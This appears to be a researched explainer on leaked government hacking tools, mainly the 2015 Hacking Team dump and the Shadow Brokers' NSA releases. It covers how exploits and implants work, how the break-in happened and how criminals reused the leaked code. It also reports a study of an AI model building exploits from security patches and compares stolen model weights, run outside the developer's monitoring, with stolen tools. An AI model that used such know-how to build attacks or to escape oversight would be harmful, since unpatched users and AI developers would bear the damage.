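# Stolen state hacking tools and surveillance software published online

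## How hacking tools work and what a thief can do with them

Intelligence agencies, police forces and militaries use specialized software to break into computers and phones. They build some of it and buy the rest from companies, and most of it works only while it stays secret. Since 2015, several collections of these tools have been published online, where anyone could download them. The best-known cases are the 2015 publication of files from the Italian surveillance company Hacking Team, the release of US National Security Agency (NSA) tools in 2016 and 2017 by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, and WikiLeaks' publication of Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) material under the name Vault 7. WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive malware outbreaks in 2017, spread with the help of code from the NSA collection. Other thieves with similar tools sold them or used them quietly.

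### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a program called Postbox that offices use to exchange documents. One of its programmers set aside memory for file names of up to 200 characters but forgot to make the program reject longer ones. When a longer name arrives, the extra characters are written into memory meant for something else. Usually this just crashes Postbox, but someone who chooses the extra characters carefully can make the computer carry out instructions hidden in them. The programmer's mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the maker did not intend. Mistakes in code are common. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and far fewer after thorough review. Only some bugs are vulnerabilities,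 and only some of those are useful to an attacker.

A researcher at a government contractor finds the Postbox flaw in January and spends three weeks writing code that takes control of the machine by sending the program a file with exactly the right name. This code is called an exploit. The maker of Postbox doesn't know about the flaw and has had zero days to fix it, hence the term zero-day. People in the trade use the term both for a vulnerability that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed and for an exploit that relies on one.

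The contractor delivers the exploit to an intelligence agency, which uses it against a foreign ministry. The exploit only gets the agency into a machine. To keep that access, the agency installs an implant, software that remains on the machine, copies documents and carries out its operators' commands. Ablon and Bogart note that reliability, desirable in an exploit, is critical in an implant because crashing the machine can ruin a sensitive operation. Implants are also hard to maintain, and they report one estimate of $1 million apiece.

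Two years later a technician at the ministry notices odd traffic, traces it to a strange file and sends the file to the maker of Postbox. The maker issues a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability. The exploit then fails on every machine that has installed the update, although an implant already in place may well survive it. Offices that put off the update are worse off than before, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of Postbox and work out the flaw from what changed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, use the term "patch gap" for the period when a fix exists but many machines still lack it. Much of the real-world harm from hacking happens in that period.

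### Who makes and holds the tools

The contractor and the agency in the example represent two of the four main kinds of holder of hacking tools. Large agencies such as the NSA employ their own researchers and also buy from contractors. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* describes how many other governments lack the staff for this and turn to the open market. Surveillance companies there sell exploits, implants and control software as a single package, ready for a police force or spy service to run.

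These companies now account for a good part of the zero-days that are detected. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's threat researchers Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. For the first time in their records, they attributed more to surveillance companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. The count includes only detected zero-days, so it probably misses the most careful users.

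The last kind of holder is the exploit broker, who buys exploits from whoever finds them and resells them, often to governments. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone that needs no action by the owner and leaves no trace, and up to $5 million for the Android equivalent, according to ForkLog. A broker does not tell Apple or Google about the flaw, because the buyer is paying for a tool that keeps working. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studies this market, told the Lawfare podcast that middlemen also sell to other middlemen, so the person who found a zero-day may never learn who used it. Several organisations can therefore hold copies of the same exploit, and a thief needs to break into only one of them.

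### Why a tool loses value once others know of it

A stolen missile still works after its owner reports the theft, but a stolen exploit may not. Vice's *It's Time to Stop Comparing Exploits to Physical Weapons* points out that the software's maker can fix the flaw the exploit relies on, and that anyone can pass on exploit code in a simple text file. These two facts explain most of what happens to a leaked tool, which becomes free to everyone and gradually stops working.

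Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, list what must happen before an exploit stops working: the victim must detect the attack, find the vulnerability behind it, analyse the weapon to learn how to recognise it, and then create and install a patch. A delay at any step keeps the exploit usable for longer. Publication shortens the early steps because the software's maker can read the code, but it doesn't make people install the update any sooner.

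A hacking tool can also stop working even if nobody has discovered it, because programmers sometimes rewrite old code for other reasons and unknowingly remove the flaw it relies on. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues found that minor updates arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. They estimated that keeping at least five working weapons in stock would cost the Marine Corps between $125 million and $375 million over five years. The range is wide largely because the lifespan of a vulnerability is uncertain.

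Ablon and Bogart conclude that the price of a zero-day comes mostly from its usefulness and scarcity, and relatively little from the labour of writing it. Once anyone can download a tool, it is no longer scarce, so its resale value falls to almost nothing, even in the weeks when it still works on millions of machines.

### How long a zero-day lasts

Before 2017 nobody outside the trade had good data on how long zero-days stay secret. Ablon and Bogart obtained records from a group of exploit developers, which they code-named BUSBY. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, but left out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive. For each one, three analysts looked for a "birth", the day the group found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, and a "death", the day an outsider made it public.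 They spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw checking databases, mailing lists and search engines. The dates for 127 exploits were good enough for a survival analysis.

The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, with a margin of roughly 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than about eighteen months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The analysts found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted how long its exploit would last, though the sample may have been too small to show one. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stock. Exploits that the group had bought from third parties lasted an average of only 1.4 years.

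A steady loss of 5.7 percent a year would mean an average life of about seventeen years rather than 6.9. The yearly rate is a median over one-year windows, while the 6.9 years come from the survival analysis, and exploits that died tended to die early. Both figures also rest on public discoveries, so they would miss a flaw that a rival spy service found and kept secret. Ablon and Bogart used public discoveries as a stand-in for what an adversary might find, and they concede that the assumption is weak. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used different data and put rediscovery at 12.7 percent overall and at 21.9 percent for Android in 2016 and 2017.

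Such numbers matter to the American government's procedure for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or report it to the maker. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose any from the NSA's stock. But a rediscovery rate measures the chance that someone else independently finds the same flaw, not the chance that someone steals the exploit, and a thief can take a whole collection at once. Theft is worse for the owner when flaws last a long time, because a thief who keeps quiet may be able to use them for years.

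The RAND figures also come from a period when people did most of the searching, so they are probably too generous for 2026. Willy Tarreau helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Duplicate reports, in which different people using AI tools find the same bug, were now arriving every day, which had "never happened before". According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers using AI find the same bugs, "often on the same day".

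Chauvin explains in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* why AI should shorten the time a flaw stays secret. An attacker's arsenal consists of the flaws the attacker has found and defenders have not. As long as both sides search only a small part of a huge body of code, they rarely find the same flaws. When AI lets defenders search nearly all of it, the attacker's arsenal shrinks towards zero, although slow patching leaves users exposed in the meantime. Owners and thieves would then both have reason to use a zero-day soon, before defenders find it. The forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* raises that possibility but also gives a good reason to doubt it, since the flaws AI finds may not overlap much with the most valuable ones that people found earlier.

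### Use it, sell it, hold it as a threat, or publish it

Somebody could copy the Postbox exploit from the contractor's server in the first year. The contractor would still have the original and might not notice the theft for months. The thief would have four choices.

A thief can use the exploit to break into machines of their choosing and spy, steal or destroy. The tool keeps its value while its use stays rare and quiet, because every break-in adds to the risk that a technician spots it. Besides the code, the thief needs targets, an implant to install after the exploit runs, and operators who know what to do when the exploit doesn't work as expected, which is common outside the laboratory. A foreign intelligence service has all of these, unlike most disgruntled employees.

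A sale is easier for that employee and can pay well. Peter Williams, an executive at a US defence contractor, sold stolen exploits to a Russian broker for about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to eSecurity Planet's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Brokerage*. A seller has a strong interest in keeping the tool secret, at least until the buyer pays. The buyer wants proof that the exploit works and that nobody else has it, but a thief can hardly prove the latter.

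A thief can also demand money or some concession in return for keeping the tool secret. This works best when the owner does not know exactly what was stolen. An owner who does know can report the flaw to the maker of Postbox, and once users have installed the patch, the thief has little left to threaten with. But the patch also makes the tool useless to its owner, so an agency in the middle of a valuable operation may hesitate to report the flaw, which gives the thief leverage.

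A thief who publishes a stolen tool earns nothing directly and gives away what a buyer might have paid for. But the agency loses the tool, and investigators can compare the code with traces from old break-ins and work out who was behind them. Criminals and other governments can use the exploit for free on machines that remain unpatched, while the software's maker gets a chance to repair the flaw. A thief who wants to embarrass an agency or win attention may value these effects more than a fee.

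A thief can use, sell and publish the same tool in turn. A thief might spy with the Postbox exploit for a year, sell a copy, and publish it once a patch has made it nearly worthless. Someone with a large collection can publish a few items to show that the rest are real. The order matters because nobody can take back a published file, and after publication there is little left to sell or to threaten with.

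### Working code and documents about code

The harm a dump can do depends largely on what it contains. If the thief publishes the finished Postbox exploit with its instructions, a person of modest skill can try it the same day. Readers of the contractor's internal memos may learn that a tool against Postbox exists, what it can do and perhaps which customer ordered it, but they still have to find the flaw and write the code. Documents can also do serious damage by exposing operations, customers and methods, though they help defenders know what to look for.

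In an intermediate case, a memo might name the exact part of Postbox that mishandles long file names, so the hardest step is already done. Ablon and Bogart found that the specialists they studied needed a median of 22 days to turn an exploitable flaw into a fully working exploit. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, but some took far longer, up to 955 days. Even so, when a thief had only a precise description, defenders used to have just a few weeks against a skilled opponent and much longer against an unskilled one.

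AI has reduced that margin. Xiao and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave models recent security patches and asked them to build exploits for the flaws the patches fixed. The model Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 18 patches for the Firefox browser, the first in just under an hour. The test ran on one component of Firefox rather than the full browser, so a real attack would have needed further steps. The model also built eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, without access to the source code. Each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, and the average cost was about $2,000 per exploit. A leaked document that describes a flaw as exactly as a patch does would presumably help an attacker about as much.

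Stolen source code, the human-readable text from which a program is built, can also help a patient thief find new vulnerabilities, even if it contains no exploit. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which spies linked to China went after technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and internal development documents that could reveal vulnerabilities in the companies' products.

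### Model weights

An AI model such as a chatbot is stored mostly as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, at great expense for the most capable models, and they determine how the model responds. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring. Some developers deliberately publish their weights online, making what are called open-weight models, while others guard the file closely. People compare the theft of guarded weights with the theft of hacking tools because both involve secret files that are expensive to make and cost almost nothing to copy. The owner keeps the original and may not notice the theft, and the thief has the same four choices. With hacking tools, there is also a decade of known cases in which somebody had to make that choice.

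## The Hacking Team dump of 2015

Hacking Team was a company in Milan that sold surveillance software to police forces and intelligence agencies. Its main product, Remote Control System (RCS), combined an implant with the servers and software needed to run it. On an infected computer or phone, RCS could read encrypted files and emails, record Skype calls and switch on the microphone and camera. In July 2015 a hacker using the name Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files. They included emails, contracts, source code and several zero-days that still worked, which made them useful to both journalists and criminals.

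### The customers

Hacking Team advertised its RCS spyware as "untraceable" to any particular government. An infected machine sent its data through a chain of relay servers rather than directly to the customer. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, followed many of these chains to their endpoints in *Mapping Hacking Team's "Untraceable" Spyware* (2014). According to The Record's *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems*, Citizen Lab found at least 20 countries using RCS, including Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Mexico, Azerbaijan, Egypt, Hungary, Italy and Kazakhstan.

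The company had always denied working with totalitarian governments, and it said it could disable the software if a customer misused it. The client list in the dump is hard to reconcile with that denial. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Day Exploits Leaked in Hacking Team Breach* names 36 countries from the list. They include democracies such as Germany, Switzerland and the United States, but also Sudan, Ethiopia, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan. All eight countries just named from Citizen Lab's findings are among the 36, so outsiders had already identified a good part of the customer base before the company's own records confirmed it. Hacking Team still denied breaking any law.

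### The break-in

Motherboard's *Hacking Team Hacker Phineas Fisher Has Gotten Away With It* describes sealed Italian court documents that give the best account of the theft. The hacker got in on 22 May 2015 through an outdated firewall and remote-access system. Administrators had already installed a newer system, but the old one was still running for one remaining user. Former employees blamed the chief executive, David Vincenzetti, for refusing to upgrade.

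On 6 June Fisher broke into the computers of the two system administrators and copied 290 gigabytes, which was most of what later appeared online. The RCS source code was on a separate development network, which the administrators had connected to the rest of the company because they didn't want to walk to another floor to manage it. Fisher found the connection on 21 June and copied the source code on 4 July. At 3:15 the next morning Fisher took over the company's Twitter account and announced, in Hacking Team's name, that it was publishing everything because it had "nothing to hide".

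Nobody at Hacking Team stopped the theft during those six weeks. Its operations manager later told investigators that no one had the job of updating software. The company also had fair warning, since in 2014 the same hacker had published tens of gigabytes of data from Gamma International, whose FinFisher spyware competed with RCS.

### Why Phineas Fisher published the files

After the Gamma leak, Fisher released a tutorial on how to carry out such an attack. CrimethInc's *Hackback talking with Phineas Fisher* quotes its stated aim "to demystify hacking" and encourage readers to do the same. Fisher promised a similar account of the Hacking Team attack once the company had had time to fail to work out what happened and go out of business. The company was still trading in April 2016, so Fisher published the account in Spanish "so we can laugh them off the internet for good", according to a tweet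 reported by Motherboard. An English version, *Hack Back* (Fisher, 2017), followed.

Most of that text is a technical manual, but its opening and conclusion are political. Fisher describes Hacking Team as a company that helped governments spy on journalists, activists and political opponents, and only occasionally on real criminals. In the conclusion, Fisher celebrates that "one person can undo years of work by a multi-million dollar company", and says that doing so took about 100 hours. Fisher also places Vincenzetti and his police customers in a tradition of Italian fascism, and dedicates the guide to the victims of a 2001 police raid on a school in Genoa.

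*Hack Back* is weak evidence of motive, since Fisher wrote it nine months after the event and could choose a flattering one. Fisher's handling of the files is better evidence. Governments and brokers were paying for this kind of material, but Fisher gave it away, and neither *Hack Back* nor Motherboard's account of the court documents mentions any attempt to sell it. Fisher did this despite being willing to steal money. *Hack Back* counts stealing from banks as ethical hacking, and Fisher paid for the servers used in the attack with stolen bitcoin. The Italian judge who closed the case also found the motives "certainly political and ideological". Later thieves had other reasons for publishing, or gave none that outsiders could check.

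Fisher kept one tool secret. Security Affairs' *PhineasFisher explained how he breached the Hacking Team* reports that Fisher got in with a zero-day exploit and gave no details of the vulnerability, probably because the device's maker had not yet fixed it. *Hack Back* ends by inviting readers to send in more zero-days. Fisher thus preserved the value of their own exploit while destroying the value of Hacking Team's. When Motherboard raised the later misuse of the published code in 2018, Fisher expressed no regret: "The threat is all the government hacking tools that are still secret".

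The police never found out who Fisher was. Vincenzetti accused five former employees of plotting the attack, but the judge called the theory "completely groundless". She also concluded that someone inside Hacking Team had connected to the network of one of the accused the day after the attack, in a clumsy attempt to plant a trail leading to him. The payments for the servers led investigators to an American whose bitcoin Fisher claimed to have stolen. Prosecutors asked to drop the case in December 2017 (Fox Business, *Italian prosecutors seek to shelve Hacking Team breach case*), and the judge agreed in July 2018.

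### The first two weeks

The most dangerous items in the dump were exploits for Adobe's Flash Player, a browser add-on for video and animations that most computers had in 2015. Criminals at the time often used exploit kits, which are packages of exploits that sit on a web page and try to infect whoever visits it. A kit normally infects only people who have put off their updates, but a kit with a zero-day exploit can also infect people whose software is up to date. The readme file for Hacking Team's first Flash exploit described the flaw as "the most beautiful Flash bug for the last four years".

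| Date in July 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | Fisher publishes the files. |
| 6 | F-Secure sees Flash attacks begin to rise. |
| 7 | Security companies report the first Flash zero-day, and Adobe issues a warning. |
| 8 | Adobe patches the first flaw, which several exploit kits already carry. |
| 10 | Researchers find a second Flash zero-day in the files, and a third soon afterwards. |
| 11 | The Angler kit carries the second exploit. |
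| 13 | The Neutrino kit adds it. |
| 14 | The RIG kit adds it. Adobe patches the second and third flaws, and Microsoft patches one in Internet Explorer. |
| 15 | The Magnitude kit adds the second exploit, a day after the patch. |
| 20 | Trend Micro reports another Windows zero-day from the files, with a patch already out. |

The dates for the second exploit come from Malwarebytes' *Another Hacking Team Flash Player 0day Uncovered (UPDATED)* (2015), which added a line each time another kit adopted it. The first exploit had spread faster. SecurityWeek reported that Angler, Neutrino and Nuclear Pack had it before Adobe's patch was ready, and that Angler used it to install the Cryptowall ransomware. Six kits carried it by 13 July, according to *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015), a post from the Finnish security company F-Secure. Hits on F-Secure's customers began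 to fall about two days after the patch, then jumped again when Angler adopted the second exploit.

Adobe fixed the first flaw three days after the dump and the other two after nine days. Nobody had reported those two to Adobe until researchers found them in the archive. Anyone who found the flaws before the researchers did could exploit them until Adobe fixed them. F-Secure's figures count attempted attacks on its own customers, so they don't show how many people were infected, or how many of those the kits would have infected anyway with older exploits. But the attacks did infect people with ransomware, and those victims had no connection to Hacking Team.

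Espionage groups began using the leaked exploits almost as quickly as criminals did. While Adobe was preparing its first patch, a group known as Wekby or APT 18, which researchers believe is Chinese, sent emails with the subject "Important: Flash update" that led to the leaked exploit, SecurityWeek reported, citing the security company Volexity. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, compared an exploit from another group, which it calls UPS, with Hacking Team's file and found that they shared five code components and many function and variable names. On 14 July, the day of Adobe's second round of patches, attackers used one of the leaked exploits against Japanese organisations, according to SecurityWeek. Darkhotel, a group known for attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi, also used a leaked Flash exploit, according to a Kaspersky statement reproduced in Eye of Riyadh's *Darkhotel cyberespionage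 group boosts attacks with exploit leaked from Hacking Team*.

Moran and Koehl (2015), in *The Italian Connection*, traced the first two Flash exploits through several spying operations that they believed to be in China. They concluded that an unknown supplier had built at least two tools for producing attacks from the leaked code and shared them among the operators, so not every group had to adapt the code itself. Attackers kept using the leaked exploits after the patches. In mid-August, a month after the last Flash patch, Desai (2015), in *Chinese Cyber Espionage APT Group Leveraging Recently Leaked Hacking Team Exploits*, described an attack on a financial services firm with exploits from the dump.

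### Attacks before the dump

Some attacks used the first Flash exploit before the dump. In late June 2015 the security company Trend Micro learned that someone was trying to hack a user in Korea. The user had probably received emails with attached documents that linked to a website hosting the exploit, and the user's computer downloaded it several times in a week. Most other visitors to the site were also in Korea, and one was in Japan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Leaked Hacking Team Flaw Used in Attacks Before Sunday Doxing*. Trend Micro dated the attacks to 1 July in the title of its own report, four days before Fisher published the dump.

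Trend Micro thought the attacker had access to Hacking Team's products, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacking Team's Flash Player Zero-Day Spotted in Attacks Prior to Breach*. A customer is the obvious candidate, since South Korea is on the leaked client list, but the attacker could also have been another buyer of the same exploit. Tsyrklevich (2015) used the leaked emails to reconstruct the dealings of a freelancer who had sold Hacking Team several Flash exploits non-exclusively, so he was free to sell them to others. The code in the Korean attack was structured slightly differently from the leaked version, which would fit either explanation. Fisher had been inside the network since May and could in principle have used or passed on the exploit, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

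Someone was already using this zero-day before the dump, against people who had no defence. The dump made it available to many more attackers, but it also led Adobe to release a patch within days, after which the exploit no longer worked on updated machines. Without the dump, it might have kept working for much longer. LevelBlue, a security company, found signs in the same files that another of Hacking Team's Flash exploits had been a usable zero-day for at least two years, until contestants at a 2015 hacking competition used the same flaw and Adobe fixed it.

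### Slower reuse of the spyware

About 80 percent of the source code of Hacking Team's spyware ended up online, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*. The leaked code included the Android version. Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days [updated]* (2015) ranked it among the most sophisticated Android malware ever exposed and warned that criminals could now adapt it. Patching Flash does not stop attackers from using published spyware, because they can install it by other means, such as tricking someone into opening an attachment.

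F-Secure documented one such case in April 2017. A spying group it named Callisto had been sending carefully targeted emails to military personnel, government officials, journalists and think tank staff, mainly people concerned with Eastern Europe and the South Caucasus. The attachments installed Scout, the small first-stage implant of RCS. F-Secure concluded that Callisto had not needed the source code, because the dump contained ready-made installers that the group could use to set up its own copy of the system Hacking Team sold to police forces.

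The second known case required more skill and came to light five years after the dump. Hacking Team had written an implant for a computer's firmware, the software on the circuit board that starts the machine before Windows loads. An implant there remains even if the owner reinstalls Windows or replaces the hard disk. In October 2020 Kaspersky reported finding a modified version of Hacking Team's implant in the firmware of two computers. It was part of a larger spying toolkit, which Kaspersky named MosaicRegressor and had traced to several dozen victims between 2017 and 2019. They were diplomats and members of non-governmental organisations in Africa, Asia and Europe, all with some connection to North Korea. Details in the code suggested, but did not prove, that the operators spoke Chinese. Few groups could have written a firmware implant from scratch, and this one avoided much of the work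 by adapting the leaked code.

Both cases came to light because a security company happened to find the infections and recognised the code, so there may well be others. The known victims are few compared with the people exposed to the exploit kits in July 2015, but they were the sort of people Fisher accused Hacking Team of helping governments spy on.

### What the public gained

But the dump also let reporters and researchers read the company's contracts and emails, and it led to the repair of at least six previously unknown flaws, three in Flash, two in Windows and one in Internet Explorer. The files showed sales to Sudan in breach of a UN arms embargo, and in 2016 the Italian authorities revoked the company's licence to sell outside Europe, according to the software firm Admin By Request. Hacking Team's successor, Memento Labs (2021), said it applies for a separate export licence for every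 contract outside the European Union.

Most of these gains came from the documents. Fisher could have published the emails, contracts and client list and kept back the exploits and source code, which did most of the harm. Adobe and Microsoft would have fixed the flaws just as well after a private report, without criminals getting the exploits first. The best argument for releasing the code too is that doing so did more damage to the product. Hacking Team told its customers to stop using the software while it investigated, and a customer could hardly feel safe running an implant whose workings anyone could study. For someone trying to put the company out of business, that was a reason to publish everything, but it doesn't justify leaving Adobe and Microsoft to discover the exploits at the same time as everyone else.

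### What became of the company

Hacking Team kept going for several years after the dump, although Fisher seemed at first to have succeeded. The day after the dump, Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote, "They are toast". In 2019 another Italian company, InTheCyber Group, bought Hacking Team and renamed it Memento Labs. The new owner told Motherboard that the company was "starting from scratch". Vincenzetti later declared Hacking Team dead. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Founder* describes the leak as what "would eventually become a deadly blow".

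Hacking Team continued to develop spyware after it was renamed Memento Labs. In March 2025 Kaspersky, a Russian company, detected a spying campaign that used a zero-day in Google's Chrome browser against Russian media outlets, universities, government bodies and banks. Kaspersky then traced the same group to attacks in Russia and Belarus going back to 2022, and in some of those it found a more advanced implant that nobody had identified before. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* reports that the implant's code contained the name "Dante", along with a version number that matched the title of a talk Memento Labs had given to police and intelligence buyers in 2023. Kaspersky did not find Dante in the March 2025 attacks, but the exploit and loader used in them shared code with it. Kaspersky could not establish who had ordered the attacks.

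Kaspersky also found that the company kept improving the old RCS code until 2022, seven years after most of it appeared online, and that the last versions had much in common with Dante. Hacking Team still had the code after Fisher copied it, so its programmers could change it until security software no longer detected it.

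## The Shadow Brokers and the NSA's tools, 2016–2017

Thirteen months after the Hacking Team dump, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. It made five releases between August 2016 and April 2017 and repeatedly tried to sell tools from the same collection, but earned very little. The last release contained the Windows exploits that WannaCry and NotPetya later used. Unlike Phineas Fisher, who explained the Hacking Team attack at length, the Shadow Brokers never gave a verifiable account of their theft. TechCrunch's retrospective, *Ghost hackers* (2026), reports that ten years later the group is still unidentified and nobody has been charged.

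### Firewall exploits, August 2016

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers posted a message titled "Equation Group Cyber Weapons Auction — Invitation" and tagged several news outlets on Twitter. Kaspersky had coined the name Equation Group in 2015 for a very skilled hacking operation that most specialists believed to be the NSA. The message linked to two encrypted archives. The group gave away the password to one as proof of what they had, and invited bids for the password to the other.

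The free archive held about 300 megabytes of tools for attacking firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* (Schneier, 2016) quotes an analysis by Nicholas Weaver, a researcher in Berkeley, who counted eight apparent exploits for firewalls and similar equipment from companies including Cisco and Fortinet. The archive also contained several versions of the accompanying implants and the scripts for running everything.

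The newest file was dated October 2013, almost three years before the leak, according to *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist. Anyone can alter such dates, but researchers found nothing in the files to suggest a later one. The tools could still do harm despite their age. Cisco had patched several of the flaws years earlier, but it had not known about one of them, which had stayed secret for about three years.

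Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a security researcher at New York University, set up a decoy machine, and within about a week of the leak someone had attacked it with one of the leaked exploits, according to Newman (2016) in *Of Course Everyone's Already Using the Leaked NSA Exploits*. The cryptographer Matthew Green compared the release to leaving "lockpicking tools lying around a high school cafeteria". But firewall exploits are of limited use to ordinary criminals, and this release led to far fewer infections than the Hacking Team dump did.

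### How researchers tied the files to the NSA

Many of the tools' code names also appeared in the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. The security company Symantec pointed out in *Equation* (2016) that this proved little, because the names were already public and a forger could have copied them.

Kaspersky compared the leaked code with Equation Group malware it had collected earlier, which made heavy use of two public encryption methods, RC5 and RC6. One step of these methods usually adds a fixed number, but the Equation Group's version subtracts a different number, which gives the same result. Kaspersky had seen this version of RC6 only in Equation Group malware, and it found the same subtraction in more than 300 of the leaked files. A reader, Evgeny Yakovlev, commented under the post that a common compiler, the software that turns source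 code into a runnable program, makes this substitution automatically to save space. The subtraction is therefore weaker evidence than Kaspersky suggested, although the leaked code also matched the older samples in other ways.

The best evidence that the tools were genuine came from a draft NSA manual in Snowden's collection, which The Intercept (2016) reported on 19 August. The manual instructed operators to label their use of a program called SECONDDATE with a particular 16-character string. SECONDDATE intercepts a browser's request for a web page and redirects it to an NSA server, which then tries to infect the computer. The same string appeared in 14 of the leaked files, in code for the same program. Since the manual had not been public before the report, a forger could hardly have known what to copy, so there was little reason left to doubt that the tools were genuine.

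### Four more releases

On 31 October 2016, a week before the US presidential election, the Shadow Brokers published a list of computers that the NSA had allegedly hacked. According to Fortune (2016), it covered hundreds of targets from the 2000s, including email providers and universities in China and organisations in Iran, Russia, Pakistan, India and South Korea. The list gave the administrators of those machines a reason to search for old intrusions and to suspect the NSA, but it could not be used to break into anything. Some specialists thought that the group simply wanted attention for its auction.

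The third release came on 12 January 2017 with a farewell message. CyberScoop reported that the release consisted of 61 Windows files, only one of which was already in antivirus databases that morning. The group said it was "going dark" but would return with the rest of the tools if somebody paid 10,000 bitcoin.

The Shadow Brokers returned on 8 April, still without the money they wanted, and published the password to the archive they had been auctioning since August. Anyone who had kept a copy could now open it. The archive probably contained the collection of tools for attacking mail servers that Schneier (2017) later described in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*. Specialists were not impressed, and Clary (2017), in *The Shadow Brokers Dump NSA Trove, Go Out with a Whimper*, suggested that the drama might now be over.

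Six days later, on Good Friday, the group published far more damaging material. Weaver (2017), in *Shadow Brokers Redux*, called the dump possibly the most damaging ever for the NSA. It included FuzzBunch, a program that lets an operator choose an exploit, aim it at a machine and launch it, much like the tools professional security testers use. It also included several exploits that break into Windows computers over a network without any action by the user. One of them was EternalBlue, which WannaCry's makers used a month later. The dump was so dangerous to the public because these exploits worked against Windows, which ran on far more machines than the firewall and mail server products targeted in the earlier releases, and because FuzzBunch made the exploits easy to use.

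The same release contained an NSA operator's working notes from about September 2013 on hacking into SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The notes named the systems at one service provider that gave access to its client banks in the Middle East, and included database queries for copying transactions in bulk. Weaver concluded that the NSA had effectively lost any access it still had there. This material harmed the agency directly but was much less useful to criminals than the Windows exploits, which put everyone with an unpatched machine at risk.

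Researchers were still learning from the files nine years later. One leaked component helped NSA operators recognise other hackers' malware on a machine and decide how to respond. For "fast16", the instruction was that there was nothing to see and they should carry on. In 2026 the security company SentinelOne identified that malware and traced it to 2005. According to SentinelOne's *fast16*, the malware secretly altered the results of high-precision engineering and physics calculations, at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.

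### The patch of 14 March 2017

For most of Good Friday, specialists believed that the Windows exploits worked against fully updated computers. Weaver suggested, half-jokingly, that people turn their machines off for the weekend. Late that night, Microsoft announced that it had already fixed the flaws, according to an update to *Hackers Warn of 'Microsoft Apocalypse' After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017). Microsoft had released the main fixes on 14 March, exactly a month before the dump. Weaver corrected his article the next morning.

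Microsoft postponed its monthly security updates for February 2017 without much explanation, and the March updates fixed several flaws that nobody outside the NSA and the Shadow Brokers was known to have found. Weaver inferred that the NSA had warned Microsoft in January, when the Shadow Brokers advertised a set of Windows tools and published a list of the file names. A former US intelligence official told CyberScoop at the time that the names looked familiar. The NSA could presumably tell from the list which of its exploits the group had.

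Microsoft had also seen the list, but file names do not show which part of Windows an exploit attacks. CyberScoop's *Shadow Brokers’ latest leak could have come from beyond NSA staging servers* quoted a source who said there was little Microsoft could do "until the files themselves are made public". Yet Microsoft fixed the flaws before the group published the files, so somebody had almost certainly told it where to look. The Shadow Brokers had no reason to warn Microsoft, because they were trying to sell the exploits, so the informant was probably the NSA. Schneier wrote in May 2017 that the agency had alerted Microsoft months in advance, though he said his account was based on conversations with people who had no access to classified information.

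The warning gave users a month to install the patch. Without the warning, no patch would have been available when WannaCry spread. But the NSA had known since August 2016 that somebody held a collection of its tools, and it apparently said nothing about these flaws until January. Weaver otherwise accepted that the agency should keep zero-days, but he argued that it had a duty to report a flaw as soon as it knew that an adversary had it.

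The patch also made the Windows tools less valuable to the Shadow Brokers, because the tools no longer worked on up-to-date computers. The group therefore had much less to lose by publishing them in April than it would have had in January.

### Five attempts to sell

Between releases, the Shadow Brokers kept trying to get paid. Figures for how much they received come mostly from the public bitcoin ledger.

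| Date | What the group offered | Price asked | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Auction of the password to the second archive | The highest bid, with a further free release if bids reached 1 million bitcoin (about $576 million) | 1.76 bitcoin (about $1,082) by 1 October |
| October 2016 | Crowdfunding, with the password going to everyone | 10,000 bitcoin (about $6.4 million) | About 10 bitcoin from all offers by January 2017 |
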